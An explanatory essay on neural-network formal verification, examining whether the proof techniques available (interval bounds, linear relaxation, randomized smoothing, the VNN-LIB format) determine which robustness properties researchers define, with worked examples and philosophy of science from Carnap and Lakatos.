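# How the availability of proof techniques shapes which AI safety properties get defined

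## What it means to define a safety property and prove it

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove mathematically that a system behaves as its designers require, whereas ordinary testing can only check a sample of cases. In an early example from 1949, Alan Turing proved that a short program for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. Researchers have since applied the approach to neural networks, the trained systems behind most current AI. Some hope to prove safety properties, such as that nobody can trick an image classifier or that an AI agent will let its operators switch it off. Before they can prove anything about a worry like these, somebody has to express it as a mathematical statement. Critics suspect that researchers tend to write the statements their methods can already handle. Defenders answer that people clarify vague worries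 by writing exact definitions, even narrow ones.

### From a stop sign to a proof

Suppose a car has a camera and a neural network that classifies road signs as stop, yield, speed limit and so on. Its makers have a concern (a worry stated in ordinary words) that the network could be fooled. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) cites a 2018 demonstration that light vandalism of a stop sign can make a vehicle miss the sign.

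Proving that the network names every sign correctly would require a mathematical definition of the right answer. Turing could prove a factorial program correct because mathematics already defines the factorial, so he had only to show that the program matched the definition. Computer scientists call this functional correctness. No such definition exists for "is a picture of a stop sign". Albarghouthi considers functional correctness unrealistic for deep learning for this reason, and adds that people train networks for such tasks because they cannot write the task down. The missing definition therefore rules out the fullest version of the concern before anyone has chosen a proof technique.

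What the makers can do is state something weaker. A property is a precise mathematical statement that a system either satisfies or does not. Albarghouthi writes properties as a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs: whenever an input meets the precondition, the output must meet the postcondition. Fix one photograph c of a stop sign, with each pixel a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Adapting the book's example of handwritten digits, one could require:

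> Precondition: |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ 0.1 for every pixel i
>
> Postcondition: class(f(x)) = class(f(c))

Here f is the network, and "class" means the label to which it gives the highest probability. If no pixel changes by more than 0.1, the label must stay the same. This is a case of local robustness, the property that neural network researchers have studied most.

The property covers only one photograph. It compares the network's answer on x with its own answer on c, so a network that consistently calls this stop sign a speed limit satisfies it. Writing "stop" into the postcondition fixes this, but then a person has to label the photograph. Albarghouthi introduces the formula as a way of saying that slight changes in brightness should not matter. But a change in brightness moves all the pixels in the same direction, whereas the formula lets each pixel move independently, so it also covers faint speckle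 that no change in brightness would produce. It doesn't cover a strip of black tape across a white letter, which shifts the pixels beneath it by nearly 1, about ten times the allowance, so a network could satisfy the property and still fail on the attack that prompted it.

One can add more properties, for contrast, rotation, white balance and so on. The specification is the written list of everything the makers require. Albarghouthi concedes that nobody can specify everything desirable, "so we have to choose some."

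One standard proof technique translates the network and the property into constraints, then uses a solver, a program that searches for solutions, to look for a counterexample. The simplest network in the book doubles its input, adds 1, and turns any negative result into 0. Suppose the property is that inputs between −0.1 and 0.1 give outputs between 0.8 and 1.2. The solver receives the constraints −0.1 ≤ x ≤ 0.1, v = 2x + 1 and y = max(0, v), along with the negation of the postcondition, y < 0.8 or y > 1.2. For these inputs, 2x + 1 always lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so no x meets all the constraints, which proves the property. The procedure is the same for a sign classifier, but with vastly more constraints.

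At this point the proof technique starts to constrain how the property is defined. The solvers handle linear arithmetic, in which formulas may add variables and multiply them by constants but not by one another. Such problems are hard in the worst case (NP-complete), yet good solvers can handle large ones. If the formulas include polynomials, the best known algorithms need doubly exponential time in the worst case. With functions such as cosine and the exponential, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every instance. Albarghouthi therefore sticks to linear arithmetic. "Every pixel within 0.1" can be written as two linear inequalities per pixel. A rotation through an unknown angle involves sines and cosines, and "any picture that a driver would still read as a stop sign" can't be expressed in linear arithmetic at all.

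The book openly acknowledges this. Its chapter on properties places no limits on what can be specified, but warns that later chapters will "constrain the properties of interest to fit certain verification algorithms". That is reasonable in a textbook, which has to teach with problems its methods can solve, but a research field would need a better reason to restrict its properties this way.

### What the proof covers

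A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can settle every case given enough time. Albarghouthi defines both terms for the translation step. A sound translation captures every behaviour of the network, since a missing behaviour might be the counterexample, and the verifier would then report a proof of something false. A complete translation adds no behaviour that the network lacks. Added behaviours might lead the verifier to report a counterexample that the network never produces, or to leave a true property unproved. Many verifiers sacrifice completeness for speed, so when one fails to prove a property, the user does not learn whether the network or the verifier is at fault.

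Soundness is a strong guarantee, but a proof covers only a model of the system, a property and a set of assumptions. The model is an idealisation. Real networks compute with rounded machine numbers, while most encodings use exact real numbers because, as Albarghouthi notes, machine arithmetic takes solvers more computation. The property is the one about c and 0.1. The assumptions cover the rest of the car. Verification research has mostly checked networks in isolation, but a car passes its video through layers of encoding and sends its decisions through actuators that run their own software. The proof about the classifier can therefore be correct even if the car drives through the junction.

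Not every property looks as arbitrary as that 0.1. In 2017 Katz and colleagues verified a network that steers an aircraft away from intruders. In Albarghouthi's retelling, one of their properties requires the network's score for doing nothing to stay under 1,500 when the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and moving slowly while the aircraft is moving fast. The network takes the action with the lowest score. Such numbers come from people who know about aircraft. An expert can describe a situation in terms of the network's inputs more easily because there are only six and each has a physical meaning, such as distance or velocity, whereas a single pixel of a road sign has no such meaning on its own.

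Even with an expert's help, specifications miss cases. Albarghouthi agrees with those in the field who think specification is harder than verification, and calls finding properties one of the hardest and least discussed problems in verification. If that is right, the value of many proofs depends on a choice of property that gets little scrutiny.

### The streetlight effect

The streetlight effect is the usual name today for the tendency to search where searching is easy rather than where the answer is likely to be. The name refers to an old joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp, though he dropped them elsewhere, because the light is better there. O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, a post to a linguists' mailing list, traced the joke to the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924, where a man searches Copley Square for a two-dollar bill he lost on Atlantic Avenue. The philosopher Abraham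 Kaplan introduced the joke to the study of method in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), where he complained that "the principle of the drunkard's search" spoiled much work in behavioural science.

Kaplan had a companion principle, the law of the instrument, which says that a small boy given a hammer will find that everything needs pounding. He was not surprised that a scientist frames problems so that they require "just those techniques in which he himself is especially skilled" (as quoted on AZ Quotes). This is closer to the stop sign case than the drunk's search is, because the drunk is still asking the right question, where the keys are. Someone who starts from "it should not be fooled" and ends with "no pixel moves by more than 0.1" has changed the question, and may not notice.

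The joke is unfair in one respect, since the drunk knows where he dropped his keys and researchers at the edge of a subject often don't know where to look. Noam Chomsky has told the same story as a description of science, which in his view has no choice but to look where the light is. Working on problems that current methods can handle may also teach researchers something that helps with problems those methods can't handle. Two philosophers, Rudolf Carnap and Imre Lakatos, worked out how that might happen.

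### Carnap and Lakatos on better definitions

Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with an exact one that can serve the same purposes. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, quote the four requirements he set in 1950: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Similarity is the loosest requirement. For example, zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, against common usage, because the new concept supported more general laws, and Carnap approved.

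The pixel property does fairly well by these standards. It is exact and simple, and it is also fruitful if that means many theorems use the concept, as Carnap's short definition suggests for logical concepts. But that definition is suspect, because a property chosen for how easily theorems about it can be proved will meet it whether or not the property matters. Dutilh Novaes and Reck require more of a fruitful concept: it should let us learn things about the original phenomenon that we could not learn with the old concept. We would then have to learn something about fooled classifiers from the pixel property, beyond facts about the property itself.

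Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing a vague concept with an exact one does not solve the original problem but only serves "to change the subject". Carnap replied, according to the *Methodology* supplement to his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear when the language improves. That is a fair answer for some philosophical puzzles, but not for a stop sign with tape on it, because the sign is dangerous however we define our terms.

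Still, exact definitions can expose real confusion, as Carnap's analysis of the word "confirms" illustrates. Carl Hempel showed in 1945 that a few plausible assumptions about when evidence confirms a hypothesis together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap found that the word had two meanings. Evidence E may make a hypothesis H probable, so that P(H | E) exceeds some threshold, or it may merely raise the probability of H, so that P(H | E) > P(H). Some of the assumptions hold for one meaning and some for the other, and the paradox came from mixing them. The distinction is useful to anyone who uses the word, even if they have no interest in the theorems.

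Lakatos went further and argued that proofs themselves produce good definitions. His example starts from a claim that Cauchy published in 1821: if a series of continuous functions converges, its sum is continuous. In 1826 Abel pointed to the series

> sin φ − ½ sin 2φ + ⅓ sin 3φ − …

which converges for every φ, and whose terms are all continuous, but whose sum jumps at φ = π. Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, describes two responses. Abel retreated to safe ground and advised stating such theorems only for functions that one can expand as power series. This shut out the exceptions, along with many functions for which the theorem is true. Seidel went back to Cauchy's proof and looked for the step that the counterexample breaks.

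In modern terms, one shows that the sum s is continuous at x by comparing s(x) with s(x + h) through a partial sum sₙ, which is continuous because it has finitely many terms. This requires sₙ to be close to s at both points. Under ordinary convergence, for each point and each margin ε, there is some N beyond which sₙ stays within ε of s. But N may depend on the point, and may grow without limit as h shrinks. The proof works if, for each ε, the same N works for all points, which is the condition called uniform convergence. In *Another case-study in the method of proofs and refutations*, an appendix to a posthumous book that went online in 2015, Lakatos calls such a notion a proof-generated concept, meaning that someone finds the hidden assumption that the counterexample violates and makes it a condition of the theorem.

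Historians dispute the details. *A Burgessian critique of nominalistic tendencies in contemporary mathematics and its historiography* (2011) presents the controversy as one about which kind of convergence Cauchy had in mind in 1821, and *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021) notes that many scholars have tried to work out what, if anything, he changed in 1853. Whoever deserves the credit, Abel and Seidel both narrowed the theorem, Abel to what the available methods could handle and Seidel to what its failure had shown to be necessary. A definition is therefore not flawed just because a proof shaped it.

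### Three hypotheses

There are, then, at least three accounts of how AI safety properties come by their definitions.

Under selection, we would expect new properties to appear soon after a technique arrives, in a form that the technique can handle. When the technique improves, we would expect researchers to use it on larger networks or to allow larger changes to each pixel, without changing the definition. We would also expect them to keep the definition after someone demonstrates a failure that it doesn't cover, such as the taped stop sign.

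Clarification is the hypothesis that trying to prove a property exposes confusions in the concern behind it. The evidence for it would be a change in how people describe the concern in plain language, including people who will never run a verifier. They might split the concern in two, as happened with confirmation, or recognize a hidden assumption, as happened with Cauchy's proof. A change in the formulas alone would not support the hypothesis.

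On the stepping-stone view, early narrow properties give way to better ones as techniques improve. Carnap's account allows this, since the result of one explication can be the starting point for the next. But Dutilh Novaes and Reck give an example that casts doubt on the view. Aristotle turned the debating practice of Plato's Academy into a definition of deductive argument, and then turned that definition into a formal system. Each step was more exact but covered less. The first excluded induction and analogy, and the second excluded every argument that did not consist of two premises and a conclusion in a few fixed sentence forms. A succession of definitions therefore supports the stepping-stone view only if the later ones cover failures that the earlier ones left out.

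The accounts can each be true of different properties, or of one property at different times, and in a young field they are hard to tell apart. Under both selection and the stepping-stone view, we would expect the early years to produce narrow properties designed to fit the available techniques. The predictions differ only once the techniques get stronger. The most useful evidence is therefore a dated record of when the technique and the property each appeared, when someone found a failure the property didn't cover, and what researchers did next.

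Robustness may be popular for reasons unrelated to the available proof techniques. Albarghouthi gives two reasons why it is the most-studied property: it is generic, and deep learning models are notoriously fragile. A generic property suits any classifier and requires no expert on road signs, so robustness may be popular because it is easy to state, whatever the solvers can do. We can test this explanation against the one based on proof techniques by looking at properties that are easy to state but hard to prove, such as "The label stays the same when the sign tilts by up to ten degrees." If researchers neglected such properties until a technique for proving them appeared, and then took them up, proof techniques influenced the choice.

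## How bound propagation and random noise favoured robustness to small changes

The aircraft network mentioned above belongs to ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of an early prototype. The system began as a 2-gigabyte table of recommended actions, and engineers trained neural networks to do the same job in under 3 megabytes. They divided two of the system's seven inputs, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, into fixed steps and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network therefore takes five inputs, one fewer than in Albarghouthi's simplified version: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

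Each network has 300 hidden neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The solver, also named Reluplex, extends a standard method for linear constraints to networks with ReLUs.

Most of the ten properties would make sense to a pilot. If an intruder is 250 to 400 feet away and approaching from the left, the network must advise a strong right turn. The solver proved this for the one network tested. If the intruder is straight ahead and closing, "clear of conflict" must never be the best-scoring advice, and the solver proved this for all 42 networks tested. The network must also never advise a strong turn when vertical separation is large. This property covers almost every position and speed, and the solver ran out of time. Katz and colleagues still listed it among the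 ten, so they were not simply choosing what they could prove.

Two of the properties were false. One said that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and slow, and it failed on 35 of 36 networks. This was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. The property was wrong and the networks were fine, which is a small case of clarification. For the other property, the solver found an input where a network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already given signs of the discrepancy, and the network needed retraining. People could tell the two cases apart because they had an idea of good advice that didn't depend on the network.

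### A property for inputs without meaning

An image classifier offers no such foothold. To write a property like the ones for ACAS Xu, someone has to mark out a region of inputs and know the right answer throughout it. With photographs, the only inputs whose right answers anyone has on file are the labelled photographs themselves, which are isolated points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Local robustness turns each point into a small region by assuming that the answer should not change nearby. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, define it as follows. A classifier F is ε-locally robust at x if, for every input x′,

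> ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε implies F(x′) = F(x)

The inputs x′ that satisfy the left-hand side make up the norm ball around x. The subscript p specifies how distance is measured. In the ℓ∞ norm, the distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel, as in the stop sign example. In the ℓ2 norm, it is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Albarghouthi illustrates the difference with a handwritten 7 with one white dot added to its black background. The dotted image is at distance 1 from the original in both norms. But the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 also contains images that are entirely black or entirely white, whereas the ℓ2 ball of that radius allows large changes to only a few pixels.

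Anyone with a classifier and a photograph can write this property down. Katz and colleagues also wrote it down for one of the ACAS Xu networks, at five arbitrary points and five radii, which required no knowledge of aircraft. For one of these points, the solver found a counterexample at radius 0.05 and proved the property at 0.025. They remarked that acceptable radii would have to be set separately for each point, but did not say how.

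Katz and colleagues also defined a global version. Whenever two inputs anywhere in the input space lie within δ of each other, each of the network's output scores must differ by at most ε. This is closer to the original worry, since an attacker will not restrict himself to photographs in the test set. To prove it, the solver has to handle two copies of the network at once, with twice as many neurons, and search the whole input space instead of a small region. They managed this only on small networks. Both versions appeared in the same paper and take a line or two to state, but the local one became the standard, apparently because it was easier to prove. Another possible reason is that the global version is harder to specify. A classifier that uses more than one label has to switch between them somewhere, so a global definition can't require that labels never change. It has to limit how much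 the scores change instead, and that limit has to be justified.

### Bounding a small network by hand

Proving local robustness means ruling out a counterexample among infinitely many inputs. The cheapest way is to follow the whole ball through the network at once. Take an input of just two numbers, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, and this network:

> h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
>
> h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
>
> m = h₁ − h₂ + 0.3

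The margin m is the score of the correct label minus the score of its rival, so the network is right whenever m is positive. At the given input, h₁ and h₂ are both 0.5 and m is 0.3.

Interval bound propagation replaces every number with a range. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, put its cost at about that of running the network twice. The smallest possible value of a difference is the smallest value of the first term minus the largest value of the second, and a ReLU applies to each end of a range separately. For ℓ∞ balls of two sizes this gives:

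| | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | [0.95, 1.05] | [0.9, 1.1] |
| x₂ | [0.45, 0.55] | [0.4, 0.6] |
| h₁ | [0.4, 0.6] | [0.3, 0.7] |
| h₂ | [0.4, 0.6] | [0.3, 0.7] |
| m, by intervals | [0.1, 0.5] | [−0.1, 0.7] |
| m, true range | [0.2, 0.4] | [0.1, 0.5] |

At radius 0.05 the whole range for m is positive, which proves the property and so certifies the input. At radius 0.1 the range extends down to −0.1 and the method fails, although the true margin never falls below 0.1. The method gets −0.1 by pairing the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂. That pairing is impossible, because h₁ is smallest when x₁ = 0.9 and h₂ is largest when x₁ = 1.1. The method allows it because it keeps only a range for each of h₁ and h₂, and doesn't track that both depend on the same inputs.

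Linear relaxation keeps that information by carrying formulas in place of ranges. At radius 0.1 neither ReLU ever receives a negative number, so both leave their inputs unchanged and

> m = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.3 = 1.3 − 2x₂

The x₁ terms cancel. As x₂ rises from 0.4 to 0.6, m falls from 0.5 to 0.1, which is its true range. This network is robust at every radius below 0.15, but intervals can certify it only below 0.075.

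The relaxation is exact here because neither ReLU switches between its two modes. Where the input v to a ReLU may be anything from a negative number l to a positive number u, the graph of the ReLU has a bend in it, and the method encloses the bend between straight lines. A typical pair is 0 from below and u(v − l)/(u − l) from above. The gap between the lines can spoil a proof. Suppose z lies between −1 and 1, and

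> m = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 0.5) + 0.1

The true margin is always at least 0.1. At z = 1, however, the first ReLU outputs 1 but its lower line allows 0, so the method can prove only that m is at least −0.4.

Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem at a bend. If z is at least 0.5, both ReLUs pass their inputs through and m is exactly 0.6. If z is below 0.5, the second ReLU gives 0 and m is at least 0.1. Since m is positive in both cases, the property holds. The method is complete, meaning that it settles every case given enough splits. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's annual competition in 2025, combines linear bounds with branch and bound (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

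Each split on a ReLU's mode can double the work, so a network with 300 ReLUs could require checking up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex reduced splitting by letting its trial solutions violate a ReLU temporarily and then repairing them. It split only when repairs to the same ReLU kept failing, and the splits never came close to 300 deep.

No such trick is likely to work for every network, because Katz and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete. They showed how to turn any puzzle of a type known as 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or c", and the task is to make all of them true at once. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

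> 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))

equals 1 if any of the three is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these results for n clauses, and the verifier has to say whether the total can reach n. Somebody with a fast method for verifying all ReLU networks could therefore solve all 3-SAT puzzles quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

### Training networks to suit the proof

That result is about the worst case, which people training a network can try to avoid. The two-input network and one that computes 1.3 − 2x₂ directly have identical margins everywhere within 0.1 of the input, so they are equally robust there. But intervals certify only the second network, because it has no terms left to cancel. Robustness and provability are therefore separate properties, and a network can be trained for both.

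In ordinary training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are. Gowal and colleagues added a second loss, computed from the worst scores that the interval bounds allow, which are the lowest possible score for the right label and the highest possible score for every other label. They began training with a radius of 0 and raised it gradually, since training was otherwise unstable. Training adjusted the weights until the crude interval bounds became fairly tight. Researchers had thought that better results would require more precise bounds.

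The usual measure is certified accuracy, the percentage of test images that the network labels correctly and that have a certificate at a stated radius. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, Gowal and colleagues raised certified accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, from 80.68% to 91.95% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, they raised it from 21.78% to 32.04% at a radius of 8/255. On photographs from the much larger ImageNet collection, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, they reached 6.13% at a radius of 1/255. Guessing would score 0.1%, so they could fairly call the result non-vacuous.

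Xiao and colleagues changed the network in a different way for the same purpose. Their method, as Gowal and colleagues describe it, discourages ReLUs from switching modes within the ball, so a solver has fewer cases to split. Albarghouthi reports a theoretical result that supports this approach: for any network that is robust in the ℓ∞ sense, there is another, as similar to it as one likes, that interval bounds can prove robust. The known construction is probably exponential in size, so the result is more a reassurance than a practical way to build such networks.

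Training a network to be provably robust lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, compares this approach with adversarial training, which trains the network on the most damaging changes that an attack algorithm can find. Adversarially trained networks resist such attacks well and are more accurate on unaltered images, but verifiers cannot certify them in reasonable time. Networks trained on bounds alone are easy to certify but noticeably less accurate. Surprisingly, the loosest bounds work best for training, apparently because they change more smoothly as the weights change. The best recent methods combine the two kinds of loss, and De Palma also trains the network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one. In February 2026 he still described the standard performance of the leading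 certified networks as "far from ideal".

A low certified accuracy can therefore mean either that an attacker could fool the network on the uncertified images, or that the network is robust on them but the verifier can't prove it. Choosing networks by their certified accuracy partly favours those whose arithmetic is easier to verify, so the proof technique affects which system gets built as well as which property gets proved.

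The test images have not grown much. Two papers from June 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, both use MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a 64-by-64-pixel version of ImageNet. The second uses a seven-layer network, which it describes as the standard architecture for this work. Larger networks and full-sized photographs required a different method.

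### Random noise as a proof technique

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g, without looking inside f. To classify an image x, g makes many copies of x, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs f on each and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to g. The noise is Gaussian, so each pixel's change follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation σ that the user chooses. Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee for this method, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the best possible one.

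Suppose f returns the winning label on at least a fraction p_A of noisy copies, and every other label on at most p_B. Then g gives the same answer at every input within ℓ2 distance R of x, where

> R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. On a bell curve, 99% of the probability lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

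The proof uses the least helpful f that fits the facts. Suppose there are two labels, A and B, f returns A on 99% of noisy copies of x, and an attacker shifts the image by δ. The worst f returns B on as many noisy copies of x + δ as it can. It can return B on only 1% of the noisy copies of x, so it does so where an image's likelihood as a noisy copy of x + δ is highest relative to its likelihood as a noisy copy of x. For two bell curves of the same width, this ratio rises steadily in the direction of δ and is constant at right angles to it. The worst f therefore returns B for everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Only 1% of the noise around x lies beyond the boundary, so it is 2.33σ from x and 2.33σ − ‖δ‖₂ from x + δ. As long as the second distance is positive, more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ fall on A's side, so the majority vote is still A for any shift shorter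 than 2.33σ, which is again 1.16.

Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so the proof depends only on the length of δ, and the protected region is an ℓ2 ball. Cohen and colleagues also proved that for any shift longer than R, some f matches the known percentages but makes g change its answer. Without more information about f, nobody can certify any shift outside the ball. They did not have to decide in advance that ℓ2 was the right way to measure small changes to a photograph, because the ℓ2 norm followed from the proof.

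In exchange, they could make f as large as the hardware allowed, because the theorem assumes nothing about f. In 2019, smoothing was the only certified method that anyone had shown to work on full-sized ImageNet photographs. Each radius below is paired with its best noise level, and standard accuracy is the same smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered images.

| ℓ2 radius | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
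| Certified accuracy | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Standard accuracy | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |
| Noise level σ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

An attacker with an ℓ2 radius of 1 could change one pixel value from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or change a thousand values by 8 levels out of 255. Vandalism can make much larger changes. A strip of black tape covering 500 white pixels changes 1,500 values (red, green and blue for each pixel) by nearly 1 each, an ℓ2 distance of about 39.

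The guarantee is also weaker in kind than a solver's, because it is probabilistic. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph and left up to a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Using more copies increases the certifiable radius only slightly. Even if f gave the same answer on every image, certifying a radius of 4σ would take on the order of 100,000 samples. Raising σ extends the radius but makes the picture harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues had to train f on noisy images to get usable accuracy, so here too the proof technique changed the network.

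### Why each technique has its own norm

Interval arithmetic works with boxes, so it can describe the ℓ∞ ball, which is a box, exactly. It can only approximate the round ℓ2 ball by the smallest box around it, as Albarghouthi points out. With thousands of pixels, the corners of that box lie far outside the ball. For an ℓ2 radius of 1, the box lets every pixel take any value from black to white, so a verifier that starts from it would have to show that the network gives every possible image the same label. Solvers for linear constraints also handle the ℓ∞ ball more easily, because an ℓ2 ball involves squares.

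Smoothing has the opposite difficulty. If an attacker may change each of d values by up to ε, the possible changes form a cube whose corners are at an ℓ2 distance of ε√d from the centre. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. An ℓ2 certificate of radius 1.16 therefore covers the cube only if ε is at most about 0.003, or three-quarters of one brightness level out of 255. Covering the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 that Gowal and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 would require an ℓ2 radius of about 12 on a photograph this size. Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 3.

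This limit holds for Gaussian noise because the converse theorem rules out any larger cube based on the same information. It need not tighten as image resolution increases. Cohen and colleagues observe that images with more pixels can tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of a 224-by-224 image gives a 56-by-56 image with a quarter of the noise, so in principle the larger image can tolerate four times the σ. R would then be four times as large, but √d is also four times as large, so the ℓ∞ radius would stay the same.

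Another kind of noise might do better. Lecuyer and colleagues had already shown that Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, gives a guarantee in the ℓ1 norm, the total size of all the changes. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other distributions would suit other norms. Since then, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), researchers have extended smoothing to regions of other shapes, including stretched ones, and proved some negative results about the method. The arithmetic above does not rule out a better distribution for ℓ∞, though in 2026 De Palma still described smoothing as most effective for ℓ2. He left ℓ2 outside the scope of his own work, which uses bounds and ℓ∞.

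Bound-based methods can also handle ℓ2 perturbations, but less well. Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with an ℓ2 method based on linear relaxation on the same small network, and smoothing won at all but the smallest radii. Researchers have tended to report results where their method does well. Mangal and colleagues remarked in a 2023 footnote that VNN-COMP, the competition mentioned above, tested only ℓ∞ perturbations, which interval methods can analyse. They cited the report on the 2021 contest, so the remark doesn't cover later years. They added that no verifier applied after training had recorded a nontrivial ℓ2 result on adversarially trained networks of the size used there. None of the reasons given here for preferring ℓ∞ or ℓ2 depends on what a real attacker can do to a camera's input, though one could defend either choice on that basis.

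However, the norm ball came from research on attacking classifiers, not from proof techniques. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015, two years before Reluplex, looks for damaging changes within an ℓ∞ ball. Mangal and colleagues say the limit was originally meant to keep the changes imperceptible to people. So the selection hypothesis doesn't explain where the definition came from. It does better at explaining which norm went with which method, why the radii are so small, and why the local version caught on and the global one did not.

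The selection explanation also fits how little the definition has changed. In 2017 Katz and colleagues required the label to stay the same throughout an ℓ∞ ball. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) stated the same condition, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. It introduced a faster search through the tree of splits, which cut average verification time by 17% to 30%. This is useful engineering, and it strengthens the technique while leaving the property unchanged, as selection predicts.

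The property about a sign that tilts by up to ten degrees has a different history. A tilt is a large change in pixel terms, so no small ball around the original image contains the tilted one. But an angle is a single number, and researchers can put a ball around the angle instead of the pixels. Mangal and colleagues cite papers from 2018 to 2023 that treat rotations and related transformations this way, and they argue from such cases that norm-ball robustness is the foundation for other kinds. The timing fits the stepping-stone view, since these later properties cover failures that the earlier one left out. It also fits selection, because researchers produced proofs about tilts once someone had found a way to describe them with a ball. Nobody in this line of work has proposed a similar parameter for the many shapes that vandalism with black tape can take.

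## How file formats and competitions limit what is verified

A verifier can only check properties written in a format it can read. Most verifiers read VNN-LIB, the format that the annual competition VNN-COMP has used since 2021. The format may narrow the choice of properties beyond the limits set by proof techniques. The competition may also narrow it, because developers want their tools to do well there.

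### What VNN-LIB 1.0 could express

A file in the first version of VNN-LIB refers to one network, with inputs X₀, X₁ and so on and outputs Y₀, Y₁ and so on. It lists linear conditions on these numbers, joined by "and" and "or". As in the solver example earlier, the conditions describe a counterexample. Take a toy sign classifier with two pixels and three labels, where Y₀ is the score for "stop". To ask whether changes of up to 0.1 per pixel can make it miss a particular stop sign, one would write, in effect:

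> 0.4 ≤ X₀ ≤ 0.6 and 0.7 ≤ X₁ ≤ 0.9
>
> Y₁ ≥ Y₀ or Y₂ ≥ Y₀

The same idea takes a couple of thousand lines for an image with 792 inputs, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*.

Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) say in *The CAISAR Platform* that the format suits local robustness because its designers had that property in mind. They judged that "the field remains primarily centered on robustness properties". They attribute this partly to the format and partly, like Albarghouthi, to how widely the property applies.

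### Comparing two runs

A VNN-LIB 1.0 file describes a single run of a single network, so it cannot express some ordinary requirements. For example, if an airline uses a network to estimate how much longer a bearing will last, the estimate should never rise as wear increases. Finding a violation means comparing the estimates for two bearings, which takes two runs. Computer scientists call such a requirement a hyperproperty. Boetius and Leue (2023) give several more in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, including a fairness rule that a person's result must not change when only a protected attribute changes. They admit that a developer can satisfy this rule trivially by withholding the attribute from the network, which is known not to ensure fairness in practice.

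Another property is Leino and colleagues' version of global robustness, which avoids the problem that labels must change somewhere. The classifier gets an extra label meaning "not robust here", and any two nearby inputs must share a label unless at least one of them has the extra label.

Boetius and Leue also show how to fit hyperproperties into the old format by building a larger network. In the bearing example, it takes two wear readings, a and b, and sorts them using the identity

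> max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b

Two copies of the original network then estimate the bearings' remaining life, and a final layer subtracts the more worn bearing's estimate from the other's. The property requires that this difference is never negative, which is a linear condition on a single run of the combined network.

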